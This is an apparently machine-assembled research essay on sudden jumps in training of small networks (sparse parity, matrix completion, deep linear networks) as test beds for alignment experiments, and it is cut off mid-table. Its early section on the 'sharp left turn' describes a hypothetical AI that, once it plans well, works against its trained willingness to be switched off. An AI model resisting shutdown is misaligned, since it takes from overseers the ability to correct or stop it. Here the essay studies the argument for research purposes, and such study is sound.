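# Sudden learning transitions in small networks: sparse parity, matrix completion and deep linear networks as test beds for alignment experiments

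## Sudden jumps in training and why alignment research wants small examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Performance usually improves smoothly and at a slowing rate, but some networks train for a long time with no visible improvement and then master their task within a short stretch. These sudden transitions interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Some of them fear that a far larger system could gain abilities just as abruptly, and that it would then lose the good behaviour its developers had trained into it.

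Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. A loss curve plots this number against training steps. At each step, the standard method, gradient descent, computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss averaged over a small batch of examples, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The factor 1 − λ applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step; many experiments leave it out by setting λ to zero. Because each batch is a random sample, the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

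A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes, and a jump is the short stretch after it in which the loss falls steeply. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks used in modern language models, to read sixteen random numbers and output a copy of the first, followed by the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. The network learns to copy the first number early. It does badly on the other fifteen outputs for a long time, while the loss stays almost flat, and then suddenly learns the whole task.

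During the plateau, the network could be searching blindly, with its weights wandering at random until they reach a solution. If the search had the same small chance of success at every step, an observer could not use the time already elapsed to predict how much longer the plateau would last. Alternatively, the network could be making hidden progress, changing steadily in ways that loss and accuracy do not show. The jump would then be the visible end of a gradual process, and an observer with the right measurement could predict it.

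Such an instrument is called a progress measure. It is a quantity computed from the network's weights or activations (the intermediate values it produces while working on an input) that rises during the plateau and predicts the jump. Gopalani and Hu's measure uses the attention map, the table of numbers that sets how much each position in a transformer draws on every other position. In their summing task, the ideal map is obvious because each output after the first should draw on exactly two inputs. Their measure is the share of all attention, counted in absolute value, that falls on the right positions. It climbs from near 0 to near 0.8 over a training run, and part of the climb comes between steps 50 and 150, when the loss is barely moving. However, they had to know the ideal map before they could define the measure, which is easy for sums of neighbours but hard for nearly everything a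 large model learns.

### The sharp left turn

The "sharp left turn" is a feared sudden gain in an AI system's abilities that its good behaviour does not keep up with. The standard source is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which argues that "capabilities generalize better than alignment". Soares expects that some AI system will at some point begin to work well far outside the situations it trained on, well enough to master physics or bioengineering without specific training in its most skilled feats. He predicts that the properties that had made it look safe will then turn out to be shallow. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes by giving them hunger and sexual desire, but once humans could reason about reproduction as a goal, they did not adopt it as their own and invented condoms.

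Soares argues that training pushes a system towards competence more strongly than towards the goals its developers intended. Many different training tasks reward the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, but nothing comparable favours the intended goals, because a system can be very good at pursuing almost any goal. He adds that competence works against some kinds of safety training. Suppose developers have trained a system to let operators switch it off. Once the system plans well, it will recognise that being switched off would interfere with nearly any goal it might have, and this will work against the trained habit.

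In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Vika (the forum name of DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna), Varma and colleagues (2022) separate the argument into three claims: capabilities will generalise to many domains; alignment techniques that worked earlier will fail during the transition; and people will be unable to intervene, because they notice too late or find no remedy in time. Their version allows capabilities to generalise either continuously or in a discrete phase transition, and the phase transition would make matters worse. They suggest that a sudden transition could happen if many skills improve steadily but depend on one that is missing. When the missing skill arrives, the others become far more useful all at once.

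Many people doubt that such a jump is coming. The most detailed criticism, Pope's (2023) *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is of the evolutionary analogy. Animals learn a great deal in a lifetime and lose it at death, but human culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a twenty-year generation. Even if only one part in ten thousand of what people learn passes to their successors, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers do not train vast numbers of short-lived learners and then delete them, so on this account they could not get a comparable jump by starting to preserve lost learning. Pope thinks AI progress could still become very fast, for instance once AI systems do much of the research, but he expects alignment techniques mostly to carry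 over.

A later review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, replies that he has explained only part of the human case. People pass ideas on, but they also sort the good ones from the bad and build on what survives, and an AI system that did all of this could go very far beyond its training data. This seems right, but it concerns what a system might discover over a long period of activity and gives no particular reason to expect an abrupt change within a single training run.

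The broadest case against large jumps is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which assumes for planning purposes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It bases this partly on history, since large discontinuities are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. It also draws on evidence from language models. Forecasts of average benchmark scores for models with ten times more training compute miss by up to 20 percentage points, though an error that large could hide a moderate jump. On single tasks, the document finds only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90 per cent, and its two examples each involved roughly a tenfold increase in compute or more. Some researchers hold that many apparent jumps are artefacts of how a test is scored. The assumption allows for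 occasional surprises on narrow tasks. It matters a great deal for strategy because, if it holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models before the next one arrives.

AI progress sped up from about 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, and found that reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer, brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that the pace doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, possibly for the same reason. Both analyses plot progress against time. Developers were changing their training methods and using more compute to run their models in the same months, so progress could have sped up over time while still growing smoothly relative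 to those inputs.

Alignment also did not collapse when the pace changed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, although too slowly for the rising stakes. This looks like evidence against the sharp left turn, but Soares said in advance that he would not count it, because he expects systems to do better and better on alignment tests right up to the turn. He concedes that this is an inconvenient feature of his theory. It means that the record of existing models can do little to settle the question while there is still time to act on the answer.

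Small networks avoid part of the difficulty. An experimenter can take a sudden jump as given, train some other behaviour into the network beforehand, and see whether that behaviour survives. The result would bear on only part of the original argument, because a system that resists being switched off needs goals and some foresight, and a network that adds up neighbouring numbers has neither. This limitation is serious because *Sharp Left Turn*, a post defending the argument, places the threat in specific dynamics that break alignment, which is a different and stronger claim than that capabilities have generalised further than alignment. A small network can still show whether gradient descent damages other things encoded in the same weights when it rebuilds the network's internals around a new capability. If it regularly does, trained-in behaviour is fragile even without any opposing goal.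 If it does not, the case for a sharp left turn has to rest on the goals.

A host is a small training set-up of this kind that has a sudden jump and room for a second behaviour. The second behaviour is a trained property separate from the capability that jumps, and the experimenter tracks whether it persists.

### Grokking and induction heads

The best-known candidate is grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2022. A small network trains on part of a table, such as sums modulo a prime number. It soon memorises every training example, but its accuracy on the rest of the table stays poor until much later, when it rises sharply. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum analysed such a network and found that it had replaced memorisation with an algorithm built from sines and cosines, so people who want a jump they can explain tend to start with grokking. However, grokking typically needs a small,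 fixed set of examples that the network sees repeatedly, often with weight decay, and the long wait before the jump adds to the compute needed. Weight decay shrinks every weight throughout that wait, so a second behaviour might fade for reasons unrelated to the jump.

Induction heads are the usual choice for experiments that need something closer to a language model. An induction head is a component of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the predicted probability of the word that followed it. Researchers at Anthropic found that these heads form in a short window early in training, when the loss drops and the model gets markedly better at using earlier text. The mechanism is simple, but a model trained on ordinary text learns many other things in the same window, so it is hard to attribute a change in a second behaviour to the heads alone. Training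 on text also takes more compute than training on a toy task.

### What a host has to offer

These difficulties suggest what to look for. A good host would meet six requirements.

1. The time of the jump is predictable, from theory or from earlier runs, so that the experimenter can place measurements before, during and after it.
2. The mechanism is known. If a behaviour disappears and nobody can say what changed in the weights, the experiment has recorded a loss without explaining it.
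3. There is a progress measure. Two networks on the same plateau can have identical losses while one is about to jump and the other is nowhere near, and a second behaviour may start to decay long before the loss moves.
4. The experimenter can bring the jump forward or delay it while leaving the task alone. This supplies the control. Continued training may wear a behaviour away by itself, and the way to tell is to compare runs of equal length in which the jump has and has not happened.
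5. There is room for a second behaviour. The network needs spare capacity and some inputs or outputs on which the behaviour shows up separately from the main task. The two must also share some weights, since a behaviour stored entirely elsewhere would survive trivially.
6. Repetition is cheap. Random starting weights can shift both the jump and the fate of the second behaviour, and one run is an anecdote.

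The second and fifth requirements are hard to meet together, because theory is most complete for very simple networks, which have little room for anything beyond their main task. Three set-ups outside the usual pair make different trade-offs between these requirements.

In sparse parity, the network receives a random string of n values, each +1 or −1, and must output the product of k of them without being told which k. The pair (n, k) gives the size of the problem. In a (50, 3) task, the values at three of the fifty positions determine the answer.

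Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. The task is solvable because the matrix has low rank, meaning that all of its rows are combinations of a few underlying patterns. The network trained on this task is a small transformer, so this candidate is the closest in design to a language model.

A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but the multiplication makes the loss a nonlinear function of the weights, so gradient descent can learn the parts of the solution in separate stages.

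## Exact solutions for deep linear networks

A deep linear network with two weight matrices turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x. The second matrix changes only how the network learns.

The smallest example has a single weight in each layer, p and q. Suppose the right output is s times the input. The loss is then ½(s − pq)², and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq).

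These equations describe gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so if both start near zero, both change slowly until they have grown. A one-layer network with a single weight w has no such delay. It follows dw/dt = s − w, so it learns fastest at the start and slows as w approaches s.

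The point p = q = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in the direction in which p and q grow together. A network that starts close to this point stays on a plateau until it has moved far enough in that direction for learning to speed up.

### From matrices to single modes

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that training a full-sized two-layer network can split into many separate copies of this small problem. The analysis starts from the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input goes with each output in the training data. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of terms called modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern v with an output pattern u, and its singular value s measures how strongly the data link the two. The network's strength in a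 mode is a = uᵀW₂W₁v, which is zero if the network does not respond to the mode and equals s once the network has learned it.

The derivation needs some assumptions. The inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance. The starting weights are aligned, so that each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer and does not interfere with the others. They are also balanced, which means that both layers carry a mode equally strongly and p = q. Gradient flow preserves the balance, because p² − q² changes at the rate 2pq(s − pq) − 2qp(s − pq), which is zero. It preserves this kind of alignment too. So a = pq = p² throughout training, and

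da/dt = 2p · dp/dt = 2p · p(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from populations that grow towards a ceiling. Growth is proportional both to what the network has already learned and to what it still has to learn. Dividing by a(s − a) and integrating gives

ln[a/(s − a)] = ln[a₀/(s − a₀)] + 2st,

where a₀ is the starting strength. Solving for a gives an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)].

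The mode is half learned (a = s/2) at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). The singular value s also appears inside the logarithm, but the division by 2s matters much more, so the network learns modes with larger singular values first.

### A worked example

Take a task with three modes of strength 3, 2 and 1, and compare two starting strengths.

| Singular value s | Half-way time, a₀ = 10⁻⁸ | Half-way time, a₀ = 10⁻⁴ | Time from 10 to 90 per cent |
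|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps, so the weakest mode is half learned after about 9,200 steps from the smaller start and 4,600 from the larger one.

The last column applies to both starts because the time taken to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of s doesn't depend on the starting strength. During that climb, the ratio a/(s − a) rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The ratio grows as e^(2st), so the climb takes ln(81)/(2s). Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without slowing the jump.

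Smaller starting values also separate the jumps. The loss in this example is ½[(3 − a₁)² + (2 − a₂)² + (1 − a₃)²], which starts at 7 and falls to 2.5, 0.5 and then zero as the network learns the three modes in turn. From the smaller start, the loss pauses clearly at each level. From the larger start, the first two jumps overlap, because the second mode reaches 10 per cent at about 1.9, before the first reaches 90 per cent at about 2.1.

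An experimenter can therefore delay a jump without changing the task. Each tenfold cut in a₀ delays the half-way time by ln(10)/(2s), or 1.15 units for the weakest mode, and does not change the final solution or the shape of the jump. Under the aligned start the modes are independent, so an experimenter can even delay one mode without delaying the others, which provides the control run that a host needs.

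The same algebra gives a progress measure, the logarithm of a. During the plateau a is tiny compared with s, so da/dt is approximately 2sa and the logarithm of a rises in a nearly straight line with slope 2s. The logarithm of a/(s − a) rises in an exactly straight line, even during the jump. For the weakest mode, starting from 10⁻⁸, a has reached only 10⁻⁴ at time 4.6. Its contribution to the loss has fallen by 0.02%, too little to notice on a loss curve, but on the logarithmic scale the mode is halfway there. Two early readings of a are enough to calculate the slope and predict when the jump will happen. Like Gopalani and Hu's attention measure, this one requires the experimenter to know the answer in advance, but here a single decomposition of the training data provides it.

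### Deeper networks wait longer

For a network of L weight matrices, again aligned and balanced, Saxe and colleagues' equation becomes

da/dt = L · a^(2 − 2/L) · (s − a).

With L = 2 this is the earlier equation. With four matrices the growth rate is proportional to a^(3/2), which is far less than a when a is very small. A four-matrix network at a strength of 10⁻⁸ grows 5,000 times more slowly than a two-matrix one.

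Integrating the equation for small a gives a waiting time of roughly a₀^(−(1 − 2/L)) / [(L − 2)s] when L is above 2. For s = 1 and a₀ = 10⁻⁸, this is about 460 time units with three matrices and 5,000 with four, compared with 9.2 with two. The duration of the jump hardly changes, since the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 1.8 units with four matrices and 2.2 with two. With four matrices, the jump therefore looks almost instantaneous compared with the wait before it.

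The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) traces the difference to the shape of the loss around the starting point. With two matrices, the loss curves downwards in some direction at the origin, so the weights escape exponentially fast. With more than two, the curvature there is zero in every direction, so the weights escape much more slowly.

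Depth also makes the time of the jump harder to predict. If the experimenter misjudges the starting strength by a factor of ten, the two-matrix forecast for s = 1 is off by 1.15 time units, however long the wait. In the four-matrix network, the same mistake changes the wait by a factor of about three. That network still has a progress measure, because 1/√a falls linearly during the plateau and the jump comes roughly when the line would reach zero. But predicting the jump this way requires measurements from the run itself.

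Very deep networks learn faster than one would expect from these numbers, provided the starting strength is not too small. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers of units on images of handwritten digits, starting from an overall mode strength of 0.001 and tuning the learning rate for each depth. The number of steps needed levelled off as depth increased. In their theory, the extra delay from depth is finite but inversely proportional to the starting strength, which has to be small to produce a plateau. Two matrices seem the better choice for an experiment that depends on knowing when the jump will come.

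### Starting from random weights

Few people start training from aligned weights. Producing them requires decomposing the data first and building the directions the network is supposed to learn into its initial weights, so it matters whether the exact solution still holds when the weights start out random, as they ordinarily do.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. They compared it with a two-matrix linear network started from small random weights, and with a nonlinear network with tanh hidden units. The formula approximated both reasonably well, although competition between modes shifted the timing somewhat. They warn that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

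Wendin and Altafini prove that training generally destroys the alignment between neighbouring layers if they are not also aligned with the data. The exact solutions still approximate training from small random weights because gradient flow conserves the imbalance between neighbouring layers, measured by W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ in the two-matrix case. This imbalance starts small and becomes negligible relative to the weights as they grow. The layers then have to carry each mode about equally, and their directions line up as the mode grows.

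*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) supports this with measurements of balance in networks with two and four matrices. When training started from random weights, the mismatch stayed roughly constant in absolute terms and shrank relative to the weights. Interference between modes was negligible for most of training, but a few pairs interfered briefly while the network was learning one of the two modes. The aligned equations are therefore least accurate during the jump, and experimenters who want to know what happens elsewhere in the network at that point should measure the interference directly.

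The network learns in stages only if its starting weights are small. In Wendin and Altafini's simulations from large weights, it learned all the modes together and orders of magnitude faster.

Stronger modes are guaranteed to be learned first only if all modes also start at the same strength. In the table above, a mode with s = 2 that starts at 10⁻⁴ is half learned at time 2.5, before a mode with s = 3 that starts at 10⁻⁸, which is half learned at 3.3. Wendin and Altafini demonstrate such a reversal in a balanced network, but they leave open whether modes are always learned in order when they interact.

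In a wide network, random starts behave nearly like equal ones. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, calculate that with H hidden units and independent random weights of standard deviation σ, the average strength of a mode early in training is Hσ² · sinh(2st). After a short initial period, this matches exponential growth from a starting strength of Hσ²/2 for every mode. The spread around the average shrinks as width increases. With 100 hidden units it is about 14 per cent, which moves the half-way time by only 0.07/s. The logarithm of a bends at the very beginning of a run from random weights, so the readings used to forecast the jump should come after that.

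Nearly equal singular values cause a different problem. Wendin and Altafini simulated a network of five matrices with four modes. When the singular values were 1.5 apart, the layers' directions approximately lined up. When the values came in two close pairs, 0.1 apart within each pair, the layers moved towards alignment while the network learned the first mode of a pair, then away from it while the network learned the second. The network still learned the right singular values and kept the two pairs separate, but its hidden layers mixed the two modes within each pair. The jumps of nearly equal modes also merge. In a two-matrix network started at 10⁻⁸, modes of strength 2.1 and 2.0 reach their half-way points only 0.2 time units apart, while each takes about 1.1 units to climb. Whoever builds the task chooses the singular values, so they can easily avoid this by spacing them well apart.

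### Noise from random batches

Gradient flow leaves out the sampling noise of stochastic gradient descent. Until recently, no equation described how this noise affects individual modes in a fully connected linear network.

Corlouer and colleagues derived one, assuming aligned and balanced weights. Each mode keeps its old rate of growth, plus a small correction and a random term. If the training labels contain no errors, the variance of the random term is proportional to

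(η/b) · L² · (s − a)² · a^(4(L − 1)/L),

where η is the learning rate and b the number of examples in a batch. The noise disappears both when the network has learned nothing of a mode (a = 0) and when it has learned all of it (a = s). In between it has a single peak, at half the final strength for two matrices and at 60 per cent for four.

The main tests used a task with modes of strength 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, 12-by-12 weight matrices, small random starting weights and fresh data at every step. By default each batch held a single example, which makes training about as noisy as it can be. In a four-matrix network, the noise measured along each mode closely followed the formula, and the predicted peaks matched the times when the network learned the modes. A peak therefore marks the jump and indicates that a mode is about to be complete. It is a weak early warning, because the mode is already more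 than half learned by then. The mode strength itself is more useful for forecasting during the plateau.

Noise did not change the order in which the network learned the modes, but stochastic training was typically slower than plain gradient descent. It was also much slower than a simulation of the continuous equation with noise included, taking 200 units of time to learn all the modes compared with 30 for the simulation. The formulas therefore cannot reliably predict when a jump will happen in very noisy training, and would have to be calibrated with a few trial runs.

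Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, partly answer the question of how much noise makes gradient flow inaccurate, using a tiny network with two units per layer, eight weights and two modes. They trained 800 copies from identical starting weights, so that only the random batches differed, and compared the average with theory. Gradient flow described the average loss curve well unless the learning rate was large and the batches were small. Their own equations, which also track how far the copies have spread apart, did much better in these noisy cases, but also failed once the spread became strongly lopsided or heavy-tailed.

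The spread between the copies grew as the network passed each saddle point and shrank again as it learned the mode. Two runs with the same starting weights may therefore differ most around the jump, which is when the experimenter is comparing them, so a difference between a single pair of runs at that point means little.

A linear host can avoid most of this trouble. Its gradient depends on the data only through the correlation matrices, so experimenters can compute these once and train without sampling noise. To include the noise that real systems train with, they can start with large batches and a low learning rate, then gradually move away from the exact solution. Label errors are best left out at first. With clean labels, the noise dies away after the last jump and the weights settle, but Corlouer and colleagues found that with noisy labels the mode strengths keep fluctuating around their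 final values, which could weaken a second behaviour for reasons unrelated to the jump.

### The accuracy well

Very small starting weights give the cleanest plateaus, but they also affect accuracy. Gusev and colleagues trained classifiers from ever smaller starting weights and found that accuracy rose quickly while the loss showed no visible change, then collapsed and recovered only much later. Accuracy was typically lowest around the time the loss began to drop.

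The mode equations explain how this can happen. A classifier picks the output with the highest score, so only the relative sizes of the scores matter. From a random start, mode strengths grow on average in proportion to sinh(2st). In the three-mode example, the strengths at t = 0.1 are in the ratio 3.2 : 2.0 : 1, close to the correct 3 : 2 : 1. If the network is wide enough for the random part of its starting weights to average out, its outputs at this point are tiny but correctly ranked. By t = 2 the ratio is about 3,000 : 55 : 1. The strongest mode now dominates the outputs, and the network classifies as if the data contained only that mode. The correct proportions return only after the weaker modes have made their own jumps.

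For two-matrix networks, Gusev and colleagues prove that accuracy goes through these stages, given enough width and a clear gap between the leading singular value and the rest. The size of the drop in accuracy depends on how well the leading mode classifies by itself. In their most extreme case, the network learns a random function that maps each of many symbols to another. Several symbols can share an output, and an output's singular value is the square root of the number of symbols that share it, so outputs shared by more symbols grow faster. In the limit of vanishing starting weights and then of growing problem size, accuracy rises to 100 per cent, falls to zero, then returns to 100 per cent and stays there, as long as the hidden layer is wide enough. The change in the loss up to the point of lowest accuracy tends to zero.

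The well does not always appear. A one-matrix network's weights move in a straight line from their starting values to the solution, so accuracy never falls if that solution classifies every training example correctly. A two-matrix network also avoids the well if the function gives every symbol a different output, because all the singular values are then equal and no mode can grow faster than the rest. With three matrices, even that task can produce a well, a case the theory does not yet cover. For deeper networks in general, Gusev and colleagues prove the rise and the collapse from random starts, but the recovery only from aligned starts.

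The effect also appeared in nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits, where it recurred with five different random seeds, and in convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs. It showed up on both training and test data and under several training methods, though the dip was smaller with Adam, a widely used optimiser. Larger starting weights made accuracy rise more steadily.

This could mislead an alignment experiment that scores the second behaviour by accuracy. Suppose the behaviour is a classification, such as giving a particular answer whenever a certain input is present, and the network learns it from very small weights alongside the main task. Accuracy could reach 100 per cent and collapse before the loss has moved. The collapse would look like damage done by the coming jump, but it would be a change in the relative sizes of outputs that were all close to zero. Experimenters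 could tell the two apart by recording the strength of the relevant modes alongside accuracy. They could also train the behaviour until its outputs reach full size before the main task begins, although the network would then no longer start near zero and the simple solution would not apply without changes.

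## Theorems on moving from one saddle point to the next

The exact solution assumes aligned starting weights, but in simulations, linear networks that start from small random weights show the same pattern of plateaus and jumps. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Training passes close to a series of saddle points, each of which causes a plateau, and the network's function becomes more complex from one to the next. For a linear network, complexity means rank, the number of modes it has learned. Mathematicians have proved the whole pattern only for a very restricted kind of network. For fully connected linear networks, they have proved the first step, and the later steps are a conjecture with good experimental support.

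### The first escape

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) determine how small the starting weights have to be in networks with L weight matrices and w units in every hidden layer. They draw the weights at random with variance w^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. At a width of 100, a typical weight is about 0.1 when γ = 1 and about 0.01 when γ = 2.

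The first theorem describes how the distances from the starting point to the nearest perfect solution and to the nearest saddle change as the network's width w grows. If γ is below 1, the distance to the nearest solution shrinks in proportion to w^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2), while the distance to the nearest saddle grows. If γ is above 1, the distance to the nearest saddle shrinks in proportion to w^(−(γ−1)/2), while the distance to the nearest solution stays about the same. At γ = 1, neither distance changes much.

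A wide network with γ below 1 therefore has only a short distance to travel, and its loss falls exponentially with no plateau. It also loses the preference for simple solutions. Jacot and colleagues trained linear networks on 20 per cent of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 and tested them on the rest. Networks with γ below 1 ended with almost full rank and did no better than guessing zero everywhere. With γ above 1, the test error approached zero, but the plateaus get longer as the network gets wider. Enlarging a host to make room for a second behaviour, while keeping γ fixed above 1, will therefore also delay the jump.

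The second theorem describes how training leaves the saddle at the origin, where all weights are zero. The width is fixed, and the starting weights are one random set multiplied by a factor α that goes to zero. Suppose the gradient at the origin has a single largest singular value, which for whitened data means that one mode is stronger than all the others. The path that gradient flow takes out of the saddle then approaches the path of a network with one unit in each hidden layer, embedded in the wide network with some rotation. Every weight matrix has rank 1 along this limiting path, which ends at a critical point of rank 1. If the network is wide enough and one mode is not enough to solve the task, this point is another saddle.

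Jacot and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 for up to three weight matrices, but for more they prove only that the probability is at least 1/2. Because the origin is flatter in networks with more than two matrices, they had to rule out training getting stuck there or at a connected saddle. They did this for three matrices and expect the result to hold at every depth.

The proof replaces the loss near the origin with the lowest-order term that depends on the weights. The fastest escape paths of this simpler loss are all of rank 1, and each corresponds to exactly one equally fast path of the true loss. Random starting weights end up on one of these paths. The argument does not require the layers to be balanced at the start, and it works for any smooth convex measure of error, including one that counts only the observed entries of a matrix. The escape time depends on the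 starting scale as it does in the aligned equations.

Gusev and colleagues point out that this is the first escape only in terms of the loss. In the accuracy well, it is the later stage at which accuracy collapses.

### Why the later saddles are harder

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the process repeats. Training would leave the rank-1 saddle along a rank-2 path, reach a rank-2 saddle, and continue until the rank is high enough to fit the data. In effect, gradient descent would search for the best solution of rank 1, then of rank 2, and so on.

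There are two obstacles to a proof. Random starting weights guarantee that training avoids the few directions from which it could not escape the origin, but nothing guarantees the same at the second saddle, because the path by which training arrives there is not chosen at random. Adding a little noise near each saddle would remove this obstacle. The second obstacle affects only networks with more than two weight matrices. In these networks, the loss at the rank-one saddle curves upwards in some directions and is flat to several orders in others, so the simple approximation used at the origin does not work there.

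In one supporting experiment, a network of four weight matrices and width 100, initialized with γ = 2, was trained to fit a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. Its loss showed three plateaus, corresponding to the origin and the saddles of rank 1 and rank 2. Jacot and colleagues also computed the conjectured route separately, by training a network of width 1 and widening it to 2 and then to 3, and the full network's path ran close to it. This agreement is reassuring for experimenters, but it doesn't give a formula for the second and third jump times. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

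### A complete result for diagonal networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) derives, with proof, the full sequence of saddles and jump times for a diagonal linear network. This network predicts one number from d inputs. Each input i has its own pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, whose product βᵢ is the input's coefficient in the prediction. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the network would behave like d separate copies of the one-weight-per-layer example. The proof allows correlated inputs, so learning one coefficient changes what remains for the others to fit.

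As the starting weights, of size α, go to zero, the trajectory approaches a sequence of instantaneous jumps, provided time is measured in units of ln(1/α). A short procedure gives the whole sequence:

1. Keep a running total for each coefficient of how strongly the loss has been pushing it up or down. All totals start at zero.
2. When a total reaches +1 or −1, let that coefficient become non-zero.
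3. Jump to the lowest loss available when coefficients with a total of +1 may not be negative, those with a total of −1 may not be positive, and all others are zero.
4. Continue the totals from there, and stop when no total is changing any more.

The procedure always terminates at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The main condition on the data holds with probability 1 for inputs drawn from any continuous distribution.

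When the inputs are close to uncorrelated and only a few coefficients matter, the network learns these one at a time, with coefficient i learned at a time of about ln(1/α)/|βᵢ|. This agrees with the half-way time for aligned networks, ln(s/a₀)/(2s), because a starting weight of α gives a starting strength a₀ of order α². When the inputs are strongly correlated, the network can learn a coefficient and later lose it. In one two-input example, the correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. The network first sets the first coefficient to +0.2, because the first input partly substitutes for the second. That coefficient drops to zero when the network learns the second one, and later becomes negative. A feature learned at one jump can therefore vanish at the next purely because of the data. An experiment that adds a second behaviour to such a network needs to rule this out before attributing the loss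 of that behaviour to the jump itself.

The theorem is exact only in the limit as α goes to zero. It doesn't give the rate at which real runs approach that limit, and Pesme and Flammarion observed that the runs match the theorem less closely after each saddle.

The result also may not carry over far beyond diagonal networks. Its proof relies on the coefficients of a diagonal network following a mirror flow, which is gradient flow on a convex loss with a different way of measuring distance. In *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) extend the analysis to a broad class of mirror flows and find that the stages do not always look the same. For one mirror flow on symmetric matrices, the rank rises in steps, but the matrix keeps moving between steps instead of staying at a saddle. They therefore advise caution in extrapolating from diagonal networks to matrix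 factorisation, which is what a fully connected linear network does, or to other architectures.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give up some of this precision to explain why so many kinds of network learn in stages. In their theory, a solution is simple if it needs few units. A unit is a hidden neuron, a kernel in a convolutional network, or an attention head in a transformer.

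Their first step shows where the saddles come from. When training has brought a narrow network to the best solution it can represent, its gradient is zero. One way to add a unit without changing the function the network computes is to copy an existing unit and divide its output weight between the original and the copy. Another is to add a unit whose weights are all zero, if such a unit outputs nothing. Each gradient in the wider network is a multiple of one in the narrow network, so it is also zero, and the narrow network's best solution is a resting point of the wider one. This point is usually a saddle, because the wider network could do better by using the extra unit differently. Repeating the construction gives a series of saddles, corresponding to networks of one unit, two units and so on.

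The second step connects these saddles. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so gradient flow keeps them identical. Similarly, a unit with zero weights keeps them at zero, and in linear networks a unit whose weights are a combination of the others' stays that way. The sets of weights that satisfy such a condition are called invariant manifolds, because training that starts on one never leaves it. A network on an invariant manifold behaves like a narrower network. If it sits at a saddle with one effective unit and a small push breaks exactly one of the conditions, it then has two effective units and can only move towards a solution that two units can express.

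Both steps are theorems that hold for many types of deep network. But random starting weights never satisfy the conditions exactly, and real training receives no carefully chosen push. For stages to appear, something has to make one new unit grow well ahead of the rest. Zhang and colleagues find two separate causes of this third step, but they analyse it only for two-layer networks, rigorously near the starting point and heuristically afterwards.

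#### Separation between directions

In a linear network, the cause is the data. While all weights are small, the part of the weights that lies along mode k grows as e^(sₖt), where sₖ is the mode's singular value. If the weights start at size ε, the strongest mode reaches full size at about t = ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then, the part along the second mode has grown to

ε · e^(s₂t) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

This number has to be small for the first stage to be clean. The theorem gives only an order of magnitude, but the ratio s₂/s₁ has a large effect.

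| s₂/s₁ | Left in the second direction, ε = 0.001 | ε needed to bring this down to 0.03 | Wait with that ε, in units of 1/s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 10⁻³ | 7 |
| 0.67 | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
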